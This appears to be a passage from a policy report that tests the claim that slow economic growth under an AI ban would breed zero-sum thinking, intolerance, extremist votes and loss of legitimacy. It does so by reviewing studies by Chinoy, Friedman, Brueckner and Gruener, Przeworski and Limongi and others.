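There is some historical evidence that trade can keep the peace without growth. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Saumitra Jha of South Asian cities where long-distance trade once required Hindu and Muslim merchants to cooperate. Those cities have more trust and less religious conflict today. The trade began centuries before modern economic growth, so the merchants' descendants seem to have learned to get on in an economy that was hardly growing. Jha did not measure zero-sum beliefs, though, and Chinoy and colleagues suggest only that a weaker sense of rivalry could plausibly explain the difference.

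### How a zero-sum situation can shape beliefs

George Foster, an anthropologist who worked in rural Mexico in the 1960s, thought that people in most pre-industrial societies saw the world as zero-sum. He called this the "image of limited good". Land, authority and social status were limited, so villagers assumed that anyone who got ahead had done so at somebody else's expense. This led to envy, fear of other people's envy and belief in witchcraft, all of which discouraged ambition.

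Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, turn Foster's idea into a model. It pairs people up, and each person's payoff is

*A*(√*x* − α√*y*) − *x*/2

Here *x* is the person's own effort, *y* is the partner's effort, *A* is the level of technology and α measures how zero-sum the situation is. When one of two shopkeepers gains sales through better marketing, α is 0 if all the extra sales come from new customers and 1 if they all come from the other's shop.

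Neither shopkeeper controls what the other does, so each chooses the effort that is best for one person alone, which is *x* = *A*² whatever the value of α. With *A* set to 1, each ends up with ½ − α. That is ½ when α = 0, but it falls to zero when α = 0.5 because the shopkeepers' efforts cancel each other out. At that point, each would end up with ⅛ if both cut their effort to a quarter, but neither has a reason to cut first.

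A belief that discourages effort can get the shopkeepers out of this trap. If both think that a jealous neighbour will curse anyone who prospers, both will work less and be better off. The belief spreads as long as its holders mostly deal with each other, and in the long run its strength settles at σα, where σ measures how far people mix with others who share their beliefs. With α at 0.5 and σ at 0.4, people expect 20% less from their effort than it really yields, so they put in 36% less effort and each ends up with 0.08 instead of nothing.

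The premise about slow growth has a problem, because *A* and α are separate in the model. If technology stops improving, *A* stays constant, and nothing in the model then makes people's beliefs more suspicious or envious unless α also rises. Slow growth would plausibly raise α, since a shop in a market that has stopped expanding can gain customers only by taking them from its rivals, but nobody has measured by how much.

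If α did rise, people in the model would at first compete as hard as before, but more of their effort would be wasted. Over time they would come to disapprove of ambition and compete less. Bergeron and colleagues conclude that such beliefs improve material welfare in the short run but reduce long-run growth. Growth might therefore slow further, as fewer people thought it worthwhile to start a company or become a scientist. The danger would then be envy and resignation rather than the revolution that Boulding feared.

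The evidence comes partly from Kananga, a city of about 1.6 million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the largest in the world without steady electricity or running water. The researchers surveyed 200 people there in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, asking whether gains in earnings, profits, trade, power and happiness come at other people's expense. People with worse job histories, or whose home villages had less rain, saw their surroundings as more zero-sum, which fits the idea that hardship shapes the belief. People with more zero-sum views were also poorer, more envious and more likely to believe in witchcraft.

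Surveys like these can't show what causes what, so Bergeron and colleagues also ran a lab experiment with people from the smaller sample. They put players in groups and gave each one some money. In one version, the amount depended on how well a player ranked in a task that took effort, and only one person in each group could get the top sum. In the other, chance decided the amount, and everyone could get the top sum. Each player could then secretly pay to destroy part of another player's money. In the ranked version, but not the other, players were more likely to do this to people who had started with more.

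This is direct evidence that a zero-sum situation can make people spiteful within a single session. But the two versions differed in more than scarcity. Winners beat the other players only in the ranked version, and people may resent losing to someone more than seeing them get lucky. Kananga also differs from a rich country under an AI ban, since it never industrialised and its people have far less to fall back on than people whose income has merely stopped rising.

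*Zero-Sum Thinking, the Evolution of Effort Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development* (Carvalho, Bergeron and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports similar patterns in international surveys outside the Congo. In these surveys, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs are more sceptical that hard work brings success. They also have lower incomes, less schooling and less satisfaction with their lives. Poverty could cause these beliefs as easily as result from them.

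### Growth in childhood and zero-sum belief

Chinoy and colleagues come closest to testing whether slow growth makes people think in zero-sum terms. They surveyed about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023 and asked how far they agreed with four statements. One was that when one income class becomes wealthier, it is usually at the expense of others. The other three made similar claims about ethnic groups, about citizens and non-citizens, and about countries that trade with each other. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1. The average was 0.51, so zero-sum belief is already common in a country whose economy has grown for 150 years.

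Younger Americans scored higher than older ones, with a gap of roughly a tenth of the scale between the oldest and the youngest. They also grew up in worse times, at least for the poorer half of the population. That group's pre-tax incomes rose by between 12% and 88% a decade before 1970, but since then the change per decade has ranged from a fall of 5% to a rise of 14%. Growth of 0.5% a year adds up to about 5% a decade, so poorer Americans have already lived through long periods of similarly slow growth. The country did not suffer the breakdown that Boulding described, but it was also getting richer overall, which made government benefits easier to pay for.

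The American figures can't show whether the young think differently because of how they grew up or because they are young. To separate the two, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, in which about 192,000 people in 72 countries placed themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". Growth has differed from country to country, so people of the same age may have grown up in a boom in one place and a slump in another. For 91,029 people, the researchers could compare the answers with growth in output per person during the first 20 years of life, allowing for age, sex, year of birth, country and the wave of the survey.

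People who grew up during faster economic growth gave less zero-sum answers. With the ten-point scale converted to run from 0 to 1, each extra percentage point of annual growth in childhood went with a score 0.0037 lower, with a margin of error from about 0.002 to 0.006. The link is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small. Someone who grew up with annual growth of 0.3% instead of 2% would score about 0.006 higher, or about a twentieth of one step on the original ten-point scale.

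| Difference between otherwise similar people | Difference in zero-sum score |
|---|---|
| Childhood growth of 0.3% a year instead of 2% | 0.006 higher |
| Moving one step up a five-step income ladder compared with one's parents | 0.022 lower |
| Being Black rather than White, in the United States | 0.048 higher |
| Having an enslaved ancestor, in the United States | 0.083 higher |

The comparison is rough because the first row uses the single question from the World Values Survey and the others use the American index. Even so, the effect of growth would have to be several times larger to match the others.

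The effect could be larger in a world of slow growth than this design can detect. The researchers control for year of birth, which removes anything that affected a whole generation in every country at once. A worldwide AI ban would slow growth nearly everywhere, and the survey can't show how people would think if no country were prospering. They might become more suspicious because they had never seen wealth grow anywhere, or less suspicious because they had no richer neighbours to envy. The single survey question is also a crude measure. Among 8,801 Americans who answered both, its correlation with the fuller index was only 0.18, so slow growth could affect people's wider outlook more than it affects this one answer.

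The true effect could also be smaller than the estimate for other reasons. A country that stagnated for twenty years may also have had a civil war, a corrupt government or a debt crisis, any of which could teach children that people get rich at others' expense. The study design controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for events like these that affected only some generations.

The study also covers growth over only twenty years of childhood, whereas the argument is about centuries. Effects might build up as parents pass their outlook on to their children. Chinoy and colleagues find some support for this in family histories: a family's rise in earlier generations is associated with less zero-sum belief today, about as strongly as a rise in the respondent's own generation. If slow growth in each of the three previous generations added as much as slow growth in one's own childhood,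 the total effect would be about 0.025, which is still modest, and would take most of a century to build up.

If slow growth causes political trouble mainly through people's beliefs, the trouble would also start late. In the estimates based on Jones's model, growth falls below 0.5% about 22 to 70 years after the number of researchers stops keeping pace. Children born then would take another 20 years to grow up, so the first adults raised entirely under slow growth would appear some 40 to 90 years into a ban.

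Social mobility may affect zero-sum belief more than growth does. Americans who stood one step higher than their parents on a five-step ladder of relative income scored 0.022 lower on the zero-sum index, about the drop that the worldwide estimate would predict from six extra percentage points of annual growth. People can move up in relative income even when the economy isn't growing. Others must then move down, but the researchers found weaker evidence that moving down made people more zero-sum. If these links are causal, which a survey can't establish, a stagnant society in which many families rose and fell might produce less zero-sum belief than a growing one with fixed classes.

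### What people with zero-sum beliefs want from politics

Even a large rise in zero-sum belief would threaten a country only if it changed what people demanded or did. In the American survey, people with stronger zero-sum beliefs wanted more redistribution from rich to poor, more help for women and Black Americans, and less immigration. Among people with no recent immigrant ancestors, those at the top of the zero-sum scale scored about 0.17 higher on an index of opposition to immigration, also from 0 to 1, than similar people at the bottom. Part of this gap arises because one of the four statements used to measure zero-sum belief is about non-citizens, and without that statement the gap shrinks to about 0.07. Slow growth would have only a tiny effect on immigration politics through this route, since a rise of 0.006 in zero-sum belief, multiplied by 0.17, would raise opposition to immigration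 by about a thousandth of the scale.

Voters in both parties also hold zero-sum beliefs, so these beliefs could disrupt a party system without a large change in their average strength. The quarter of Democrats with the strongest zero-sum beliefs were unusually likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2016, and were the most opposed to immigration among Democrats. Republicans with the strongest zero-sum beliefs were the least opposed to redistribution in their party. A party that offered redistribution and closed borders might therefore take voters from both sides.

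The link between zero-sum belief and support for redistribution could partly ease the conflict that Boulding expected. He assumed that the rich would resist every loss and exploit the poor if they could. But Chinoy and colleagues found this link in every income group, and it was stronger among households earning over $100,000 than among those earning under $25,000. People who think the rich got their money at others' expense seem more willing to support redistributing it, even when they are well off themselves. If stagnation spread that view, higher taxes might become easier to pass. However, the survey took place in a country where incomes were still rising, and people may feel less generous when a tax would leave them poorer than the year before.

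## Economic growth, tolerance and votes for extreme parties

Boulding reasoned that politics would turn ugly without growth, and Benjamin Friedman looked for the same pattern in history. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he argued that when most people's living standards are rising, a society tends to open up opportunities, tolerate minorities and immigrants, provide for its poor and strengthen its democracy. When living standards stagnate, he argued, this progress stops and often reverses. His claim is close to the second premise of the argument against an AI ban, and economists have since tested parts of it against surveys and election results.

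### The two comparisons people make

Friedman (2006), in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, a lecture that draws on the book, argues that people judge their income against what they or their families had in the past and against the incomes of people around them. Economists have a great deal of evidence for both habits. Friedman also assumes, and says this is simply an assumption, that the two comparisons are substitutes, so people who are doing well by one care less about doing well by the other.

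People can judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their parents or with their neighbours, and growth can put everyone ahead only in the first comparison. If doing better than their parents makes people care less about staying ahead of their neighbours, they will put up less resistance when immigrants or minorities start to catch up. Once growth stops, people can feel well off only by staying ahead of others around them.

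To illustrate, suppose someone lives better than their parents by a fraction *p* and better than their neighbours by a fraction *r*, and their satisfaction is ln(1 + *p* + *r*). If they are level with their neighbours, the marginal value of getting ahead of them is 1/(1 + *p*).

| Growth a year | How much better off than one's parents, after 25 years | Value of getting ahead of the neighbours, compared with no growth |
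|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 61% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 88% |
| 0.3% | 8% | 93% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

On these numbers, slow growth leaves people almost as keen to beat their neighbours as no growth would. But the formula assumes, as Friedman does, that the two comparisons are substitutes. If satisfaction were (1 + *p*)(1 + *r*), they would be complements, so doing better on one would make people care more about the other, and growth of 2% would make people 64% keener to get ahead of their neighbours. Some people who come into money do seem to behave like this. Theory alone can't settle whether growth softens rivalry, so Friedman's case depends on the historical record.

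At an IMF (2006) forum on the book, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby highlighted a second psychological effect. People hate losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so in a stagnant society those who fear falling will fight harder than those who hope to rise.

The two comparisons also explain why Friedman ties tolerance to the rate of growth and not to the level of income. *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (Friedman, 2007) quotes Adam Smith's observation that people get used to whatever they have, so a high income soon stops feeling like an achievement. A poor country that grows fast can therefore become more liberal before it is rich. South Korea was very poor when it began to grow fast in the early 1960s, and it turned from a dictatorship into a democracy over the following decades. But if Friedman is right, a high income doesn't protect a country from the effects of stagnation,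 and a ban that stopped growth at today's American incomes would do as much political harm as one that stopped it at half that level.

Friedman is concerned with longer periods than recessions. In a talk that the Carnegie Council published as *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), he said that people compare today with ten or fifteen years ago, or with a generation ago. Young adults compare the start of their careers with that of their aunts and uncles, and older people consider their children's prospects. Most statistical studies of growth and politics cover shorter periods, so his thesis is closer to the time scale of an AI ban, though a generation is still much shorter than a century.

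### American history and the exception of the 1930s

Friedman's main evidence is 150 years of American history. The table follows his account, with some details from Davis and Knauss's (2013) summary in *The moral consequences of economic growth*.

| Period | How most Americans were doing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1880s and 1890s | A long agricultural depression and the Panic of 1893 | Agitation against immigrants; minorities lost voting rights |
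| 1900 to the First World War | Growth returned | Communities welcomed immigrants and built high schools to "Americanize" them |
| Early 1920s | Two downturns after the war | Congress passed discriminatory immigration quotas; the Ku Klux Klan reached its peak |
| 1930s | The Great Depression | The New Deal widened opportunity |
| 1950s and 1960s | A long expansion | Civil rights laws, new welfare programmes and an end to the quotas |
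| 1973 to the early 1990s | Stagnating incomes | California and other states tried to deny public benefits to immigrants |
| Late 1990s | Strong growth | Immigration faded as an issue |

Six of the seven rows fit the thesis, but Friedman chose the periods and events knowing how things turned out. Congress passed the harsher of the two quota laws in 1924, when the economy was growing again, and kept the quotas through two decades of strong growth after 1945. It also cut back welfare in 1996, in the middle of a boom. If an event can come anywhere from two to twenty years after its economic cause, it is easy to find a cause for most events. Friedman accepts that growth did not drive every change in American attitudes, but he thinks it would be even more foolish to say that it had nothing to do with them.

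The United States also kept growing over the whole 150 years, so stagnation in the table means only a decade or two in which growth paused or did not benefit most families.

The 1930s are the great exception. Incomes collapsed, and Americans responded with the New Deal, President Roosevelt's programme of public works, social insurance and labour rights, which reached many groups that earlier governments had left out. Friedman suggests that the distress was so severe and widespread that people felt they were all in trouble together, and that this overcame their urge to compete. Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, gives another explanation in Equitable Growth's *Review of Ben Friedman's "The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth"*. He thinks the Depression ruined so many farmers and shopkeepers that the Protestant middle class discovered interests in common with immigrant and non-white workers,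 though he calls this a guess.

Nigel Ashford, a political scientist at the IMF forum, denied that the 1930s were an exception. In his view, the New Deal prolonged the Depression, strengthened unions that mostly admitted only white workers, and made scapegoats of bankers, so it was the kind of bad policy one would expect from a stagnant country. Ashford and Friedman largely agree on the facts of the 1930s, but they judge the decade differently because they disagree about what counts as progress.

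Friedman defends his thesis by citing the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's remark that a single exception cannot falsify a historical hypothesis. That is fair for a claim about tendencies, but less convincing when the American record holds only about seven episodes and the exception is the worst slump among them. Friedman also lists three European exceptions: Bismarck's social insurance in the 1880s, the Asquith government's reforms in Britain before the First World War, and the French labour accords of the 1930s. Davis and Knauss, however, summarising the book, count British reforms of Asquith's time as support for the thesis.

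The exception matters less for the argument about an AI ban, because it concerns a collapse in income rather than slow growth. The two long stagnations in the table, in the 1880s and 1890s and from 1973 to the early 1990s, both fit the thesis. If Friedman is right that a depression can bring people together, slow growth might even be worse for tolerance, because its harm is too small and gradual to have that effect.

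### What counts as moral decline

Other reviewers objected to how Friedman measures moral progress. Wilkinson, in a review that shares the book's title, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, admired the scholarship but thought Friedman drifts from a broad Enlightenment idea of progress towards the values of Americans who favour a large welfare state. Hill (2006), in another review with the same title, similarly objected that Friedman treats the welfare reform of 1996 as a loss of openness. Hill saw the reform as a serious effort to fix laws that discouraged work and weakened families. Hill also thought Friedman had left too many awkward cases unexplained for the thesis to apply generally.

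These objections also bear on the second premise, though neither reviewer was considering it. Much of what Friedman calls retreat, such as smaller welfare programmes and tighter immigration rules, is ordinary democratic politics. A country can do all of it without violence and without anyone doubting the government's right to rule. Friedman's American evidence mostly shows a lack of generosity rather than the instability that the second premise requires.

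At the IMF forum, the MIT economist Simon Johnson questioned the link between growth and democracy. Countries that grew more between 1970 and 2003 ended up with more political freedom. But he said it is very hard to find a link between changes in income and changes in democracy over twenty, thirty or even a hundred years. Friedman replied that countries may or may not gain many freedoms, but they don't lose them once they have them. He said he could not imagine what would make Americans take the vote away from Black citizens.

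If freedoms are hard to take away once won, stagnation under a ban would mostly halt progress, a much milder outcome than political breakdown. But the history Friedman recounts includes a reversal, when Southern states took the vote away from Black citizens in the decades around 1900. He also expected China to become noticeably more democratic within his lifetime if it kept growing as it had. China has grown a great deal since then and is still a one-party state.

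### A test with survey data

Davis and Knauss wanted to know whether Friedman's thesis held beyond the few Western countries that supply most of his evidence. They used a question from the World Values Survey, an international poll, that asks people to place themselves on a scale from 1 (people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves) to 10 (the government should do more to provide for everyone). They averaged the answers for each country and survey, which gave them 154 observations from 84 countries between 1989 and 2007. The question measures support for the welfare state, so it tests only the part of Friedman's thesis that concerns generosity and provides little evidence about tolerance of minorities.

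The growth rate made no detectable difference, whether measured over one year, five years or ten. Support for government provision was higher when growth had sped up. If growth in the latest year was 5 percentage points above the average of the previous five years, support was about 0.18 points higher, roughly a fifth of the standard deviation across all observations.

Inequality followed the same pattern. Its level made no difference, but when inequality, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, rose 4 points above the country's long-run average, support fell by about 0.24 points. People seem to respond to a change from what they are used to, and then adjust.

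If these links are causal, a lasting slowdown would make people less generous only temporarily. If growth dropped overnight from 2% to 0.3%, support for government provision would fall by about 0.06 on the ten-point scale, then recover within about five years, once the recent average growth rate had also dropped to 0.3%. Under a ban, growth would probably fall more slowly. If it fell from 1% to 0.5% over 33 years, as in one scenario based on Jones's model, each year's growth would be only a few hundredths of a point below the recent average. Support would fall by less than 0.002 points, far too small a change for a survey to detect.

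Davis and Knauss do not claim to have shown causation. 37 of their 84 countries appear only once, and when they compared each country only with itself, the effect of growth disappeared, perhaps because they had too little data. Growth also had no significant effect in the richer half of the sample, although Friedman draws most of his evidence from rich countries. In that half, rising inequality reduced support.

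Davis and Knauss's longest measure of growth covers only ten years, but Friedman's mechanism works over a generation. Chinoy and colleagues found that faster growth during the first twenty years of life was associated with slightly less zero-sum belief. Friedman's thesis may therefore hold weakly over longer periods than Davis and Knauss examined.

### Slow growth and far-right votes

Intolerance threatens a political system when enough people vote for it. In *Growth and Extremism*, Brueckner and Gruener (2016) propose a reason why slow growth might lead people to do so that doesn't depend on envy of their neighbours. In their model, an extreme party takes the income of one group and shares it among everyone else. Voters outside that group gain at first, but they can't be sure that the party won't take their income next. Growth raises future incomes, so people have more to lose by taking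 that risk.

In Brueckner and Gruener's model, people prefer the extreme party if their income is below a threshold. Suppose the party robs a random tenth of the population in each generation, voters care as much about the next generation's income as about their own, and satisfaction is the square root of income. With 25-year generations, the threshold is then 91% of average income if the economy grows by 2% a year, 99% if it grows by 0.5% and 103% if it doesn't grow. These thresholds are far too high for a real democracy, because the model leaves out every other reason to reject such a party, but slower growth raises them and so widens the party's appeal. As a share of average income, the threshold is the same in rich and poor countries, so a rich country that stops growing is as exposed as a poor one. Brueckner and Gruener thus reach the same conclusion as Friedman with a different argument.

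In the model, by contrast, slow growth should not win votes for a party that would simply tax the rich to help the poor, because everyone knows in advance who would pay.

To test this, Brueckner and Gruener used Eurobarometer polls from 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002, which asked about 1,100 people in each country twice a year how they would vote. On average, far-right parties had 1.6% support and far-left parties 4.1%. After allowing for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them at once, they found that far-right support was about 0.14 percentage points higher when growth was one percentage point lower. They got a similar result using changes in oil prices, which hurt some countries' growth more than others', so the link is probably not due to extremism damaging the economy. As the model predicts, growth had no consistent effect on the far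 left.

These results apply to slow growth as well as to falling output. Each lost percentage point of growth had about the same effect whether or not the economy was still expanding, and average growth over the previous two or five years mattered too. This makes the study the most direct evidence that slow growth alone helps extreme parties, though five years is much shorter than the decades the argument concerns.

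The effect is small. Growth of 0.3% instead of 2% would raise far-right support by about 0.24 percentage points, from 1.6% to 1.8%. In the eight countries with more equal incomes the effect was much larger, nearly one point for each point of growth lost, which would mean a rise of up to 1.7 points. An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Global crisis and political extremism* (published under the spelling Brückner and Grüner), put the effect higher, at roughly one point for each point of growth lost on average and up to two in more equal countries. Even so, the two economists did not expect far-right parties to win majorities unless growth fell about as far as it had in the 1920s. Rao, Raschky and Tombazos (2018), in *Political extremism and economic activity*, used swings in world mineral prices to isolate changes in European output and concluded that even small changes in output per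 person had a large impact on the far-right vote.

Far-right parties have since grown much more than the 2016 estimate could explain. Alternative for Germany won about a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election. At 0.14 points of support for each point of growth, growth would have to fall by seven percentage points to account for one point of that vote. *The Political Economy of Populism*, a survey by Guriev and Papaioannou (2020), also covers trade, automation, financial crisis, identity politics and online media. *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements*, a more recent survey by Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier, notes that many of these parties share a hostility to immigration, globalisation and the establishment. Slow growth may increase hostility to all three, but so can many other things.

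Automation stands out on this list because an AI ban would slow it. If workers turn to populists when machines take their jobs, a ban that kept stronger AI out of offices would reduce one cause of populism while adding to another, slow growth.

### Depressions and financial crises

Falling incomes have done far more political damage than slow growth. The Nazi Party won 2.8% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after the Depression had hit Germany harder than any other European country. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) studied interwar elections across countries and found that hard times raised the far-right vote, which depended on cumulative growth and not just growth at the time of the election. If output falls by 5% a year for three years and then levels off before an election, people are still 14% poorer than before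 when they vote.

The effect was greatest in countries with a short history of democracy and where small parties could easily enter parliament. *Right Wing Political Extremism in the Great Depression* (2012), an earlier version of the study, stressed that it was greatest of all where depressed conditions were allowed to persist. A new extreme party was therefore unlikely to do well in the United States, which had a long democratic history and an electoral system that shuts out small parties. This may explain the American exception as well as the sinking ship explanation does.

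Whether cumulative growth would matter in the same way under an AI ban depends on what people compare their income with. After thirty years of 0.3% growth, people would be about 9% richer than at the start, but 40% poorer than if growth had been 2%. Unlike interwar voters, they would not have lost income they once had. People who had grown up expecting 2% growth might still feel cheated, as might those who could see a country outside the ban growing faster. Their grandchildren would have less to compare themselves with if every country grew slowly.

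In *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) describe a study of more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. After a financial crisis, the vote share of far-right parties rose by about 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% to 13%. They report no such effect after normal recessions, or after severe shocks that did not start in the financial system, in a passage that DeLong (2015) reproduced in *Must-Read*. This seems to conflict with Brueckner and Gruener's results, but both findings could be right, because a change of a tenth or two of a percentage point is easy to miss in election results.

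The effects of a crisis also fade. According to the summary that Strether (2015) quotes in *The Predictability of Political Extremism*, the first five years are critical, and after a decade far-right voting no longer differs significantly from its historical average. Only the increase in the number of parties in parliament seems to last.

If companies cancelled data centres at the start of a ban and unemployment rose for a year or two, the results of Funke and colleagues suggest that the far right would gain little. But if the collapse of AI companies brought down the banks and funds that had lent to them, extreme parties could gain for five years or more. A government that wanted its ban to last would therefore have good reason to protect the financial system on the day the ban took effect.

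### Growth that reaches most families

Friedman's thesis is about the living standards of most people, and the size of the economy matters only because it makes higher living standards possible. He told the IMF forum that his story was about people between the 10th and the 90th percentiles of income. In his review, which Oxford University Press excerpted in *Stiglitz reviews 'Moral Consequences of Economic Growth'*, the economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the debate should be about which policies bring growth that lasts, is shared fairly and leads to a more tolerant society.

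Average income in the United States has sometimes grown much faster than the income of a typical family. Between 1973 and 1993, income per person rose by 1.7% a year, but the income of the median family, the one in the middle of the distribution, rose by only 0.3% a year. The gap is a rough measure because, as DeLong points out, families were also having fewer children and more of their members were going out to work.

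The median American family, like the poorer half of Americans, has already lived through decades of slow income growth while the overall economy grew. Friedman argues that this caused a backlash against immigrants, affirmative action and welfare. Elections still decided who governed, and no large part of the country rejected the system.

Friedman attributed the widening gap mainly to technology, which raised the pay of people with scarce skills and cut the pay of others. He thought the gap might narrow again once technological change slowed, as more workers learned the scarce skills and companies found ways to manage with fewer people who had them. An AI ban would slow technological change. If average income grew by only 0.5% a year but everyone shared in it equally, the median family would do slightly better than it did between 1973 and 1993.

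In the survey by Davis and Knauss, changes in inequality mattered more than changes in growth in the richer countries. This suggests that an AI ban could offset some of the political harm of slow growth by narrowing income gaps. But Brueckner and Gruener found that slow growth helped the far right most in countries where incomes were fairly equal. Voters there may be more confident that they will benefit from growth, and so have more reason to turn against the government when growth stops.

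## Legitimacy, civil conflict and war between states

The second premise is that prolonged slow growth makes governments lose legitimacy and leads to violence. This is a stronger claim than that the far right gains votes, since a far-right party with a fifth of the vote can change a country's laws without bringing down its system of government. Researchers have studied loss of legitimacy, violence and war between states mostly in countries that were poor or whose incomes had suddenly fallen. An AI ban would not make a rich country poor, and it would cause a sudden fall in income only if it set off a recession. Evidence that poverty or a slump brings down governments therefore supports the premise only if slow growth has the same effect.

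### Legitimacy and effectiveness

In *Some Social Requisites of Democracy* (1959), the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset called a political system legitimate if it can keep people believing that its institutions are "the most appropriate or proper ones for the society". He distinguished legitimacy from effectiveness, which is how well the system delivers results such as prosperity. For example, a junta that runs a booming economy can be effective without being legitimate.

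Lipset thought that legitimacy could make up for a lack of effectiveness, so a democracy people believe in is more likely to survive a depression or a lost war. But these crises usually end within a few years, while slow growth under a ban could last for generations. People might stop believing in institutions that had disappointed them, their parents and their grandparents.

### Income, slumps and the fall of democracies

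In *Modernization* (1997), Przeworski and Limongi followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and counted how often a democracy became a dictatorship. The table groups their counts by income per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| Income per person | Yearly chance that a democracy fell, if income had just fallen or stood still | Yearly chance, if income had just grown |
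|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| $2,001 to $6,000 | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| Above $6,000 | 0.7% | 0% |

Poverty was the greatest threat to democracy. Where income per person was below $1,000, one democracy in eight collapsed each year. A slump roughly doubled the risk in poor and middle-income countries, but rich democracies nearly always survived one. Above $6,000, income fell or stood still in 136 of the years observed, and only Argentina's democracy collapsed, at an income of $6,055. American income in 1989 was three times as high.

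Przeworski and Limongi suggest that fighting to establish a dictatorship is a worse gamble in a rich country. The winner takes everything instead of a share, but extra income is worth less to people who already live comfortably. Rich countries also take longer to rebuild what the fighting destroys. Both reasons depend on a country's income, not its growth rate, so a rich country whose income stopped rising would still be protected from dictatorship. Friedman argued that a high income does not protect a country from the effects of stagnation. He could be right about tolerance even if rich countries rarely lose their democracy, since a stagnant country can become more hostile to immigrants and still hold elections.

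Slow growth in itself seems to have mattered little. Democracies growing at less than 5% a year had a 1.7% yearly chance of falling, compared with 1.3% for those growing faster. But the slower group includes countries growing at 4% as well as 0.3%, so the comparison is a poor test of the growth rates expected under a ban. Przeworski and Limongi also found that only the latest year's growth mattered, not growth over longer periods. If that is right, a democracy is no more likely to fall in a given year after fifty years of slow growth than after one.

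Slow growth is still an indirect danger, however, because it brings more years in which income falls. Suppose growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so that about two-thirds of years are within 2 points of the trend. Income then falls in about 16% of years if the trend is 2%, and in 44% of years if the trend is 0.3%. Across all the democracies in the study, 5.2% fell in a year after income had dropped or stood still, against 1.6% after growth. At these rates, slowing the trend from 2% to 0.3% would raise a democracy's yearly chance of falling from 2.2% to 3.2%. This probably overstates the effect, because a dip of half a percent does less harm than a slump. The estimates also average over many poor countries, and for rich ones both would be close to zero.

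The record of rich democracies is less reassuring over a century than it looks. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above an income of $6,055 per person without a collapse, but that threshold is the highest income at which any democracy did collapse, so the count above it had to be zero. If the true risk were 0.4% a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no collapse in 736 years, and each democracy would have about a one-in-three chance of collapsing within a century. The data also stop in 1990. In recent decades, elected leaders have sometimes weakened courts and the press without a coup, and a count that sorts every country into democracy or dictatorship can miss this.

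Coups follow a similar pattern. Przeworski and Limongi cite John Londregan and Keith Poole, who studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that coups were 21 times more likely in the poorest countries than in the richest, and less likely when the economy was growing.

If poverty is the main danger, slow growth could matter most in poor countries, by keeping them poor for longer. A country with an income of $2,000 would need about 55 years to reach $6,000 if it grew by 2% a year, and about 220 years at 0.5%. A ban would not necessarily slow poor countries that much, because they can grow by copying what rich countries already do, such as planting better seed and using better machines. But copying gets harder as a country catches up, and a rollback would take away AI tools that might have made it easier.

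### How democracies win support

Lipset treated legitimacy as something a government can fall back on. *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues, 2023) studied where it comes from, using surveys from more than 110 countries. It compared people of different ages within the same country, who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Those who had lived under democracy longer supported democratic institutions more strongly. Nearly all of this effect came from democracies that had done well on economic growth, control of corruption, peace and stability, and public services.

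This is the best evidence that generations of slow growth could harm legitimacy. It suggests that democracies that perform well gain legitimacy over time, and that someone who has spent thirty years in a failing democracy is hardly more attached to it than someone who has just begun to live in one. Under a ban, older people would keep the loyalty they formed in better times, and as they died, younger people with less reason for loyalty would replace them. Legitimacy would decline slowly, and a country could hold normal elections for decades in the meantime.

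But growth is only one of the four kinds of success that Acemoglu and colleagues consider. A country that stopped growing could still have honest officials, safe streets and good schools. Governments pay for schools and police out of taxes, so slow growth would make these things harder to improve, but a rich country already has most of them.

If voters judge their government's success against other countries, a worldwide ban might do less harm to legitimacy than a national one, even if it slowed growth just as much. The cases of Japan and Italy can't show whether this is true, because both had long periods of little growth while their neighbours kept growing.

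### China's reliance on results

China is the most important country whose government relies on economic results for support. The Communist Party does not let other parties compete for national power, so it can't justify its rule by pointing to an election victory. Commentators often call this "performance legitimacy". In Lipset's terms, it is closer to effectiveness than to legitimacy, because people who believe in a government only while incomes rise are satisfied with its results. Slow growth should threaten a government that depends on such satisfaction more than one that people accept for other reasons.

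The Chinese Communist Party has already been through a large slowdown. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, the political scientist Michael Beckley noted that China's growth rate had halved within a decade, and he expected debt, foreign protectionism and an ageing population to reduce it much further. The party is still firmly in power in 2026, which shows that this kind of government can survive the end of a boom. But half of China's old growth rate is still many times faster than the slow growth the argument is about.

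Beckley thinks China has become more repressive as growth has slowed. If so, the Communist Party's survival is weak evidence of its legitimacy, because a government that loses public support can stay in power by adding police. Opinion polls are weak evidence too, since people in a one-party state have reason to hide their opposition from pollsters.

In Przeworski and Limongi's data, about 2.6% of dictatorships became democracies in a year after income had fallen or stood still, compared with 1.8% after growth, a smaller difference than among democracies. However, they observed dictatorships with incomes above $6,000 for only 62 years in all, so their study provides little evidence about a dictatorship as rich as China is becoming.

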